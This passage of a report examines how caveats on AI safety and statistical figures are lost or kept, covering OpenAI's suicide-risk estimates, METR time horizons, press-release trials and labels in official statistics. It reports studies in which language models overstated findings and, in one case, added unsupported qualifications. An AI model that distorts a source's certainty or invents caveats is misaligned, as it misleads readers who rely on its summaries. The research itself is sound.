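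The 0.073% is the closest match in what it measures, though it comes from another model's traffic and from classifiers that Anthropic had already adjusted to refuse less. The 1.74% is the closest match in subject, since the new system also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Sharma and colleagues don't give its unit. Anthropic's choice was neither the most nor the least flattering available. The new classifiers very probably stop fewer harmless requests than the original ones, but the 87% has no clear meaning.

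### From 0.15% to over a million people

The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users each week have conversations that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent." It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The first rate counts users and only explicit signs, while the second counts messages and includes implicit signs.

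OpenAI attached several caveats to the estimate. It called the result an initial analysis of conversations that are hard to detect and measure. It warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change, and that later measurements may not be comparable. In footnotes, it added that some users appear in more than one risk category, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, which is a common problem with rare behaviour.

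OpenAI gave no headcount, but news reports calculated one by applying the 0.15% to ChatGPT's weekly users, then about 800 million. The result was 1.2 million, reported as "over a million people" a week. The conversion is useful because a million people in distress can sound negligible when expressed as 0.15%. Rounding down also leaves some room for error, since the phrase would remain true if up to a sixth of the flagged users were false positives and the system had missed nobody.

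The real margin could be much wider. The true number of users is the flagged number multiplied by the detector's precision (the share of flagged users who are real cases) and divided by its sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags). OpenAI has published neither figure for this estimate and doesn't state whether it corrected the 0.15% for the detector's errors. If it didn't, hypothetical but plausible values for precision and sensitivity give very different headcounts.

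| Precision | Sensitivity | Users with such conversations each week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 750,000 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.2 million |
| 80% | 50% | 1.9 million |

Where OpenAI placed each caveat affects how likely it is to reach a newspaper. OpenAI put the words "initial analysis" and a caveat about the difficulty of measurement in the same sentence as the 0.15%, and repeated both beside its estimates for psychosis and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. A journalist who quotes the whole sentence keeps them. The warning about material changes is several paragraphs earlier, and the one about false positives is in a footnote, so a journalist has to look for them. A headline that contains only the headcount omits all of these caveats and the word "potential".

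The caveats also rule out other calculations that readers might make from the headcount. Adding OpenAI's three estimates (0.07% for psychosis or mania, 0.15% for suicidal planning and 0.15% for emotional reliance) gives 0.37%, or about 3 million people. But the categories overlap, so the number with at least one of these signs could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 3 million. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would be even worse, since many of the same people probably return each week.

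OpenAI's new GPT-5 model gave acceptable replies in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had picked the conversations for their difficulty, and it warned that error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic". The remaining 9% therefore can't be applied to 1.2 million people to estimate that 108,000 a week got a bad reply. The warning is a caveat about permitted use, and anyone who finds the 91% in a summary could easily miss it.

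### METR's 4 hours 49 minutes

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is how long the work takes a skilled human. METR gives a model well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

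In late 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so its upper end was about 11 times its lower end. The estimate was much less precise than a figure stated to the minute suggests. In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind the original work wrote for METR that "we mean those error bars" and that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

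That post lists ways people misread the time horizon. The horizon isn't how long an AI can work on its own, since models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. It also doesn't apply to all kinds of work. On tasks that involve using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, which would turn 4 hours 49 minutes into about three to seven minutes. It doesn't mean people can hand over any task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of task lengths, the same number the rule of three gives for ruling out a failure rate above 1%.

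A manager who reads "half the time" as even odds on every task could be wrong about most of them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new results, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

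The estimate soon became outdated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released at the end of January, used a larger set of tasks and put Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The new estimate was well inside the old interval. But METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the others, so the new estimate still needed a caveat about measurement, even though its interval was narrower.

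By March the same problem had returned with a newer model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the number literally, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. In May METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. This is a good place for a caveat because anyone who looks up a result there will see it, but a screenshot of an older chart won't include it.

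### What readers made of METR's chart

METR's author has said that the important number was always the speed at which horizons grow, not the horizon of one model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside check, supports this. It recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would turn a five-hour horizon into one of about two hours or eleven and a half.

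The doubling time still needs a caveat about the period it covers. In METR's original trend, for 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In its January update, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which would be about 7-fold growth a year, and 89 days for models since 2024, which would be about 17-fold.

Readers often left out the caveat that the result applied only to software tasks. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, criticised the chart but defended the paper on this point, because the paper never applied its result to tasks in general. Social media posts about the paper did, and none that Marcus had seen considered that a trend in software might not hold elsewhere.

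Coast FM's news story *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) explains that the chart assesses software development, but two sentences later it credits METR with finding that "AI is getting twice as good" about every seven months. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as good in any general sense, and METR's author had warned a month earlier that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can automate.

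The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) did much better. It says that optimists, pessimists and chief executives had all found support in the chart, then explains that METR measures neither job losses nor the chance of an AI takeover. It also mentions that *MIT Technology Review* had called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The person who wrote METR's list of misreadings had complained to that magazine about people stripping the caveats from METR's results.

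METR published another update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, says the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer than the original ones. By then the figure of 4 hours 49 minutes was only of historical interest. The May notice about results above 16 hours concerned the earlier set of tasks. Caveats need version numbers, as figures do, so that nobody attaches this one to newer results without checking that it still applies.

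Newsroom America kept the update's most important limit in its headline, which adds that AI models lag on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful. However, the summary gives the original doubling time as four months instead of seven. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for models since 2023.

### The Frontier Lag audit

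Caveats can also be missing from the original paper. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for academic papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept the 18,574 that evaluated a model. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval: 47.3% to 57.9%) state conclusions about "AI" as a class instead of the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could examine gave the date of the evaluation.

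In their invented example, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and dated model, without web search or other tools, and write in the abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis, which changes very little, because the abstract had already left out which model was tested. A doctor who reads both has no way to know that a stronger model might have passed.

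Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model of the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, but they had to estimate the dates of most evaluations. For the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may exaggerate the gap, or researchers who record dates may also choose newer models. Because the missing dates make the audit less certain in either case, anyone who quotes the 10.45-point gap should also include the 3.52-point figure.

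The audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests on newer models, and a general statement about AI can be true even if the researchers tested only one system. Their audit covered capability, so the 52.5% may not hold for safety figures. To prevent such gaps, they propose a 13-item checklist for authors, which journals would enforce.

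### How often caveats disappear

The histories of these three figures show that caveats can disappear, and that even a company can lose the caveats it wrote itself. They can't show how often this happens, because the figures were not chosen at random. All three are famous, at least two of them partly because people misread them. Few people would have written about a figure that kept its caveats through five restatements.

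Even a random sample of three figures would have been too small to show how often published figures lose a caveat. If all three had lost one, the true share could still be as low as 37%, because at that rate all three figures in a sample would lose a caveat 5% of the time. The choice of restatements also affects the result. A search for distorted versions of METR's chart will find many, but it won't show how many people read an accurate one.

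The audit has a proper sample, but it estimates how often researchers leave a qualification out of an abstract, not how often a qualification they included is lost later. Measuring that loss would require drawing safety figures at random from the documents that first reported them, finding every later mention, and recording which caveats each mention kept, even if it kept them all.

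## Experiments on readers, journalists and AI summarisers

Researchers test how a caveat affects readers by randomly assigning people texts that differ only in the caveat. This effect can't be learned from the histories of famous figures, which show only that caveats disappear. The experiments have mainly used official statistics and health news, so applying the results to AI safety figures takes some care.

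### Ranges, sentences and the word "estimated"

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people in Britain, that compared ways of saying a number is uncertain. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.5 without a caveat, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence.

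The researchers pooled the four experiments using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of individual answers. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. A randomly chosen reader who saw the range would trust the number less than a randomly chosen reader who saw no caveat about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For a reader who saw the sentence, it would be about 65%. The range made almost no difference to trust in the people who produced the number.

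Van der Bles and colleagues therefore recommend giving the number followed by a range. The invented pilot's refusal rate would be written as "1.5% (between 0.7% and 3.2%)". They also tried this format on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of a real story about unemployment. Readers who saw the range thought the unemployment rate was slightly less certain than readers who saw only "3.9%" did, but trusted it about as much. The readers had chosen to take part, and about three quarters had a degree.

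Adding only the word "estimated" did not detectably change how certain the number seemed to readers, either online or on the BBC site, and "around" did no better. Poynter describes an analysis of hundreds of thousands of news articles and papers which suggests that journalists may be replacing precise numbers with words like "roughly". A reporter who turns "between 0.7% and 3.2%" into "roughly 1.5%" may think the caveat is still there, but readers probably won't notice it.

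The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers, because the sentence said outright that the number was uncertain, while the range left readers to infer this. In the third experiment, a milder sentence that avoided the word "uncertainty" did not significantly lower trust, but "±99,000" after the number did. How bluntly writers state uncertainty may matter as much as whether they use words or numbers. Other studies have had mixed results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites one in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists.

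Preserving trust may also be the wrong goal for a caveat on a weak figure. Statisticians have good reason to protect trust in unemployment figures, which come from a large, long-running survey. The pilot's 1.5% comes from six conversations that an AI judge marked as refusals. If readers trust that number almost as much after reading the caveat, the caveat has arguably failed. The experiments measured how people felt about a number, not whether they made better decisions with it, so they can't show which format suits a weak figure.

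### Narrow and wide ranges

In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, the width of a range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Some of the 877 participants saw a range half as wide as the original, and others saw one twice as wide. Trust was slightly higher with the narrow range than with the original, but doubling the width had no detectable effect on trust. The researchers suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was large.

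The researchers calculated all three ranges from the same data, using a 68% confidence interval for the narrow one, 95% for the middle one and 99.99% for the wide one. Participants saw only a minimum and a maximum, so they couldn't tell the confidence level. A developer could make a figure look more precise in the same way. With the same conversations, lowering the confidence level from 95% to 68% would narrow the pilot's interval from 0.7% to 3.2% down to 1.0% to 2.2%.

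A range should therefore come with its confidence level, though many readers won't know how to interpret that either. Adding what the width means for a decision would probably help more, such as "this range is too wide to show whether refusals rose or fell".

### What readers assume when there is no label

A range covers only sampling error. The closest thing researchers have tested for conveying doubts about coverage or measurement is a label that rates the evidence as a whole. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed American adults a graphic that put the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission at 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. Everyone saw the same numbers, but some versions described the quality of the evidence as "high" and others as "low".

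In the first trial, which had 949 participants, the "low" label reduced trust in the information from 4.7 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who saw this label also thought eye protection was less effective and were slightly less likely to say they would wear it. The second trial, with 1,191 participants, added a version with no label.

| Label on the evidence | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness |
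|---|---|---|
| "High" quality | 4.68 | 4.65 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| "Low" quality | 4.07 | 4.11 |

Schneider and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that people without a label responded as if the evidence was of high quality. The unlabelled version did not differ significantly from the "high" one, but its averages are about two thirds of the way from "low" to "high", and a small real difference is quite possible. Their other explanation is that people assume evidence is of middling quality and react more strongly to bad news about it than to good news.

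Leaving out a "low quality" label makes weak evidence look stronger than it is. A developer that publishes a refusal rate from a pilot without such a label gets some of the credit that a well-tested rate would deserve. Schneider and colleagues see a dilemma for health officials, who may want people to wear eye protection even though the evidence for it is weak. A developer has a less respectable reason for leaving out the label, since it benefits from its product seeming safe.

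The label affected people's opinions more than their plans, and in the second trial it had no significant effect on whether they intended to wear eye protection. In the first trial, people who were better with numbers seemed to react more strongly to the difference between "low" and "high". If that holds for regulators and engineers, a quality label could be more useful to them than to the general public, but both trials sampled only the public.

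### Counts and vivid cases

Safety reports often print examples beside their rates, and one disturbing chat transcript may affect readers more than any percentage. Vaccine safety has a similar problem. The United States collects reports of health problems after vaccination whether or not the vaccine caused them, so a single report can be frightening without showing what caused the problem. According to *Trends in Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Safety Concerns and Adverse Event Reporting*, summaries of these reports, especially of the serious ones, can increase trust and willingness to accept the vaccine.

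This result is encouraging for developers that publish counts of harmful replies. But a table of counts contains no story about a sick child, so the result doesn't show that an explanation can offset a detailed case. A developer that wants to publish counts and transcripts together would be wise to test the page on readers with and without the transcripts.

### What journalists keep

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial on press releases. Nine British press offices, at journals, universities and research funders, sent them 312 releases about health research shortly before publication. For about half of these, the researchers suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. In a typical case, they suggested saying that an observational study could not show that wine had caused a higher cancer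 risk. For an overlapping group, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence, for example by changing "increases" to "may increase". The press offices could reject these suggestions. Coders who didn't know what each release contained then checked 2,257 news stories.

When a release included a caveat about cause and effect, 20% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with under 1% when the release had none.

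These percentages compare releases that included the sentence with releases that didn't, and the press offices influenced which releases included it. In the randomised comparison, 15% of stories had a caveat in the groups that received the suggestion and 10% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But press offices had already begun adding such sentences on their own, and they turned down many of the suggestions. The researchers estimate that 40% of releases had the sentence in the groups that received the suggestion, against 17% in the others. If including the sentence raises the share of stories with a caveat by 20 percentage points, that 23-point gap between releases would produce a gap of about 5 points between stories. The trial found a 5-point gap, which is what we would expect if the larger effect is real.

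An earlier observational study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), found a similar pattern. The odds that a news story included a caveat about cause were 9.5 times as high when the press release had one.

Caution was more likely to reach the news when it was part of the claim than when it was in a separate sentence. For observational studies, 56% of news headlines were cautious when the press release's headline was, compared with 23% when it wasn't. For the main claims, the shares were 64% and 34%. In the randomised comparison, suggesting wording that better matched the evidence had a small but significant effect on headlines, with 56% matching the evidence compared with 52% otherwise.

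For a safety figure, this favours "3% of English launch-week conversations" over "3%" explained two paragraphs later. The disadvantage is that a claim has little room for caveats. "May" fits into a headline but, unlike a separate sentence, doesn't tell readers why they should be careful.

### Whether caveats put readers off

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) asked people to read short science stories and rate them from 0 to 100. A general caveat, which said only that more research was needed, lowered ratings of the researchers' confidence by 14 points. A specific caveat, which also explained the problem, lowered them by 19. Neither changed how interesting people found the story, though press officers could reasonably fear that caveats make stories dull. In a later experiment, a more appealing topic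 raised interest by 10 points, while a caveat changed it by only 0.2.

Even caveats that made no sense lowered perceived confidence by 6 points. One was introduced as a "caveat" to a study of testosterone and empathy, but described activity in a brain area that had no bearing on the conclusion. The same material did not lower perceived confidence when it was introduced as an exciting development.

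Bott and colleagues take this as a reason to include a caveat even when most readers won't understand it. But if people respond partly to the word "caveat", a routine warning on every figure could lower confidence in the good figures as well as the bad ones. The specific caveat had an extra effect, which suggests that readers take in some of the content, so a label should name the defect where possible.

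To test professional judgement, the researchers put 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom and asked which of 20 press releases deserved a story. Caveats had no detectable effect on their choices. When explaining their decisions on releases with a caveat, the students mentioned it or the need for more research only 17 times, and gave 306 other reasons, such as novelty and audience size. The sample was small and consisted of students, not editors. But Adams and colleagues' trial, which measured what real news organisations published, also found no sign that caveats reduced coverage of press releases.

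However, ratings of interest don't measure what people will share. Someone may find a carefully qualified post interesting and still share the blunter version. This matters for METR because much of its audience saw its chart on social media.

### AI summaries in 2024 and early 2025

Many people now learn about research from chatbot summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, in early 2024 and March 2025. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a result to a whole category instead of the people studied, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

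Some of the changes were serious. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period. Other changes were slight, such as changing "was associated" to "is associated". The percentages below include both kinds. They come from summaries of 100 medical abstracts, and only 20% of those abstracts contained a generalised conclusion.

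| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking the models for accuracy made most of them worse, and across the study it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, but they didn't test this. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

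The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries. In their abstract, the researchers describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the two claims differ. For LLaMA 3.3, the paper reports odds 39 times those for the original abstracts. The share of texts with generalised conclusions started at 20%, so it could grow at most fivefold, and in the paper's table it grew about four and a half times.

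*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sweeping claims. It suggests that Peters and Chin-Yee's result may arise because models find such claims more believable than people do. Peters and Chin-Yee tested models that developers have since replaced, so their result shouldn't be used as a current error rate.

### Newer models

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of newer models. They asked five models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.5, to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. Another AI model then judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original.

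Even a plain paraphrase changed the certainty of between 38% and 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. Rewriting them in the style of *The New York Times* changed the certainty of between 44% and 75%. Most of the models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a report said that a lung disease might explain a feature on a chest X-ray, and the paraphrase said that it did.

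Repeated rewriting made this worse, though much of the damage happened at the first step. The Claude model raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share after five would have been 67% if each paraphrase had independently raised certainty in a fifth of the sentences and none had lowered it again.

These results depend on a judgement that people find difficult. The 129 people who compared pairs of sentences agreed only weakly with each other. The AI judge matched the group's average opinion better than a typical member did, but that average may itself be rough. Testing single sentences is also artificial, because a summary of a whole report can drop a caveat entirely.

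Some recent models add too many caveats instead of dropping them. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. The researchers counted qualifications with no basis in the text the model had received. In paragraphs analysing results, the originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words, while GPT-6 Astra's versions had 1.30. GPT-6 Astra also retracted about 8% of the original claims. The Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no unsupported qualifications.

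Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. AI reviewers gave higher scores to versions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, but human readers in a small study found those versions harder to read.

An invented caveat could harm a safety figure as much as a missing one. If a model adds "these results may not generalise to other languages" to a figure that already covers forty languages, readers have no way to know that the developer didn't write it. Readers who see enough invented caveats may start skipping the real ones.

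### Asking a model to keep the caveats

The effect of telling a model to be careful depends on the model and the wording. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked older models to be accurate, the models made broader claims. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph, it added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as when their request mentioned peer review. It added almost none when they asked it only to polish the text. Belem and colleagues found that special prompts reduced changes in certainty but did not eliminate them.

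Technical settings don't offer a reliable fix either. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. In their data this cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues tested greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, as it does at temperature zero. This made the distortion worse in every model, mostly by adding certainty. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so both may be right, but anyone relying on this setting should first test it on their own task.

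Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* quotes an outside expert who thought a deeper analysis of prompts might have improved Peters and Chin-Yee's results. That seems fair, because the instruction "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify which details matter. A prompt could list the details to keep, such as the sample size, the language and the unit, and someone could then check the summary for each of them. A developer that has already recorded its caveats could write such a prompt for every figure it publishes.

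### Where the caveat stands, and who reads it

The experiments on readers show how a caveat affects people who have read it, not whether they would have reached it on their own. Bott and colleagues always put the caveat at the end of the story, but participants had to click through every block of text to get there. Someone skimming a 100-page safety report can skip it. The evidence from press releases is more relevant to real publications, and in those studies caution in the headline or main claim did best.

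*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals. Still, many AI tools can open only a paper's abstract, so they may miss a caveat that appears only in the discussion.

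None of the experiments tested a footnote, which is where OpenAI put its warning about false positives. A footnote would probably be lost more often than a sentence in the main text, since a journalist or a program can copy the paragraph without it. There is also little evidence on symbols. Schneider and colleagues mention earlier comparisons of letters and symbols for rating evidence, but their own trials used words.

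A bracketed range suits the public and reduces trust only a little, but a journalist may drop it when rounding the figure. A full sentence makes the uncertainty clearer to readers, but journalists are more likely to leave it out. Developers can reduce this problem by using both, with the most important limitation inside the claim and the explanation straight after it. For example: "In a pilot of 400 volunteers' conversations, an AI judge marked 1.5% as refusals (95% interval: 0.7% to 3.2%). Nobody has checked the judge's decisions."

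### Applying the results to AI safety figures

Readers' tendency to give unlabelled evidence the benefit of the doubt plausibly extends to AI, because it doesn't seem specific to eye protection. Journalists' reliance on the wording they receive plausibly extends to AI too. AI companies' announcements serve as press releases, and a reporter on deadline is unlikely to discover independently that a flag rate came from a shadow deployment.

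People are divided about AI, but their opinions may have less effect than expected on how they react to caveats. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration figures, people who opposed immigration trusted the number less from the start but reacted to the caveats in much the same way as everyone else.

The results on trust in the source are less likely to transfer. The experiments measured trust in civil servants, statisticians and the writers of official reports. A company that publishes a refusal rate is describing its own product, so readers may take a caveat as a sign of honesty or as an excuse prepared in advance.

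The caveats also differ. Those in the press release trial were about cause and effect, and those in most of the reader experiments were about a number that might be slightly higher or lower. A safety figure more often needs a caveat about who was in the sample, what the judge missed, or whether the rate counts messages or people. These are harder to explain, and the experiments don't show whether readers will misread "3% of conversations" as 3% of users.

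Developers could test this cheaply by giving some readers a 3% figure without its caveats and others the same figure with them. They could then ask both groups how many users were refused and whether refused users need a right of appeal. This would measure readers' understanding and decisions instead of their trust.

A test of AI summarisers would be even easier. Suppose 20% of summaries keep a caveat when it has its own sentence, and 40% keep it when it is part of the claim. By the formula for comparing two rates, a developer would need about 80 summaries of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The summaries should cover different figures, because summaries of the same figure resemble each other, as conversations from a single user do. The developer would also have to repeat the test for each new model, since GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra erred in opposite directions.

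## Labelling systems in official statistics, medicine and road safety

Statistical offices have published preliminary figures for decades, because central banks can't wait for every firm to report before setting interest rates. Some offices mark weak values with a code, and others withhold them. Medical journals mostly restrict what researchers may claim from such values. Each approach has failed in ways that an AI developer publishing a model's refusal rate could easily repeat.

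### One letter beside the number

Statistical offices and central banks exchange data using SDMX, a technical standard that allows each value to carry a status code. The office that produced the value normally chooses the code. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) has more than twenty codes, and several could apply to a pilot figure.

| Code | Name | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Provisional | The office used its standard method but almost certainly expects to revise the value |
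| E | Estimated | The value rests on limited data, ad hoc sampling or a pilot |
| G | Experimental | The definitions or collection methods are still under development |
| U | Low reliability | Users should know that the quality is low |
| R | Excludes subcategories | The value leaves out part of what it should cover |

The invented pilot's refusal rate of 1.5% could be labelled E, G or U, and also R if it was meant to cover every language but covers only English. "Provisional" would be the wrong label, though a press office would probably choose it. It implies that the method is sound and the number will settle as more data arrive, but the pilot's judge is unchecked, and collecting more conversations won't fix that.

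The weakest part of the system is its default. Where the status field is optional, users can assume that a value without a code is "normal", which usually means that the office is confident in it. If a warning code is lost, users may therefore think the figure is more reliable than it is. In November 2025 SDMX added codes for an unknown status, but they help only if someone enters them.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, uses a shorter list, including p for provisional, e for estimated, u for low reliability and b for a break in the series. The list has no letter for experimental data, so a pilot value would have to be marked e or u. Since January 2025, Eurostat has listed its confidentiality codes separately, and a capital P in that list does not mean provisional. Portugal's statistics office, INE, marks provisional values with & and extremely unreliable ones with §. Few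 readers will know any of these codes without looking them up.

The letters also get lost when people download the data. Many analysts fetch Eurostat's figures with a package for R, a statistical programming language. According to RDocumentation, the package drops the flags unless the user asks for them, and *get_eurostat_data*, a function in another package, has the same default. Without the flags, the analyst can't tell an estimate from a final count.

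Totals and averages are harder to label, because someone has to decide which flag they inherit. In *Aggregating flags*, Mészáros compares three methods on the same six values, flagged P, BP, U, PE, D and U (BP and PE are two flags each, and D means that the definition differs).

| Method | How it chooses | Flag on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Takes the flag that ranks highest on an agreed list, here B | B, break in series |
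| Frequency | Takes the most common flag; P appears three times | P, provisional |
| Weighted frequency | Adds up the weight behind each flag; U has 11 of 20 units | U, low reliability |

All three answers are partly true, but choosing any one of them drops the other warnings. Eurostat has too much data to settle such cases by hand. In February 2019, its database held about 32 million values for the EU as a whole, and about 5 million of them had a flag.

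### Withholding the number

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) removes percentages that are too imprecise. Many of its reports have no room for error bars, so *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out a rule that a computer can apply.

1. Withhold the percentage if the sample is smaller than 30, either as counted or after allowing for clustering.
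2. Otherwise, calculate a 95% confidence interval by the Clopper–Pearson method, which tends to give slightly wider intervals than necessary.
3. Withhold the percentage if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide. Publish it if the interval is no more than 5 points wide.
4. For widths in between, withhold the percentage if the interval's width is more than 130% of the percentage itself.

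An official at the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) reviews percentages based on no events and percentages from surveys with too few independent sampling units. When NCHS withholds a figure, it gives the reason in a footnote. This system works better than any other when people copy figures, because the unpublished figures cannot be repeated without their caveats.

A fixed threshold produces some odd results. If a chatbot refuses 10 of 100 health questions, the interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. Its width is 127% of the estimate, so NCHS would publish the figure. With nine refusals, the width is 136% of the estimate, and NCHS would withhold the figure. But the share of questions that the chatbot did not refuse, 91%, easily meets the threshold. NCHS would publish that share with a footnote warning that its complement may be unreliable, and readers could use it to calculate the withheld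 figure. Parker and colleagues accepted this because withholding both percentages could hide important information.

The more serious limitation is that the rule tests only precision. NCHS would publish the pilot's 1.5% without a mark, because its Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.6% to 3.2% and stays less than 5 points wide even after allowing for five conversations per user. Yet about four of the six refusals were probably the judge's mistakes. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the standards don't address measurement error or people who fail to answer. The Oregon Office of Health Analytics' *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* (2024) cover some of this by allowing analysts to withhold a survey figure because the sample was biased, but an analyst has to notice the bias first because no formula can trigger the rule.

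NCHS also has a separate standard for counts and for rates per head of population. It requires at least ten events, according to Parker (2022), *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*. NCHS would therefore withhold the pilot's count of six refusals but publish the 1.5% calculated from it.

### "Official statistics in development"

British statisticians use a phrase, "official statistics in development", instead of a letter. The phrase, which replaced "experimental statistics" in September 2023, marks new or changing figures that the producer is still testing with users. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Official Statistics in Development* limits the label to cases in which users need to know about the development to interpret the figures properly. The producer must publish a development plan and open the release with an account of the methods and quality. The Government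 Analysis Function's *Publishing official statistics in development* makes the producer solely responsible for adding and removing the label.

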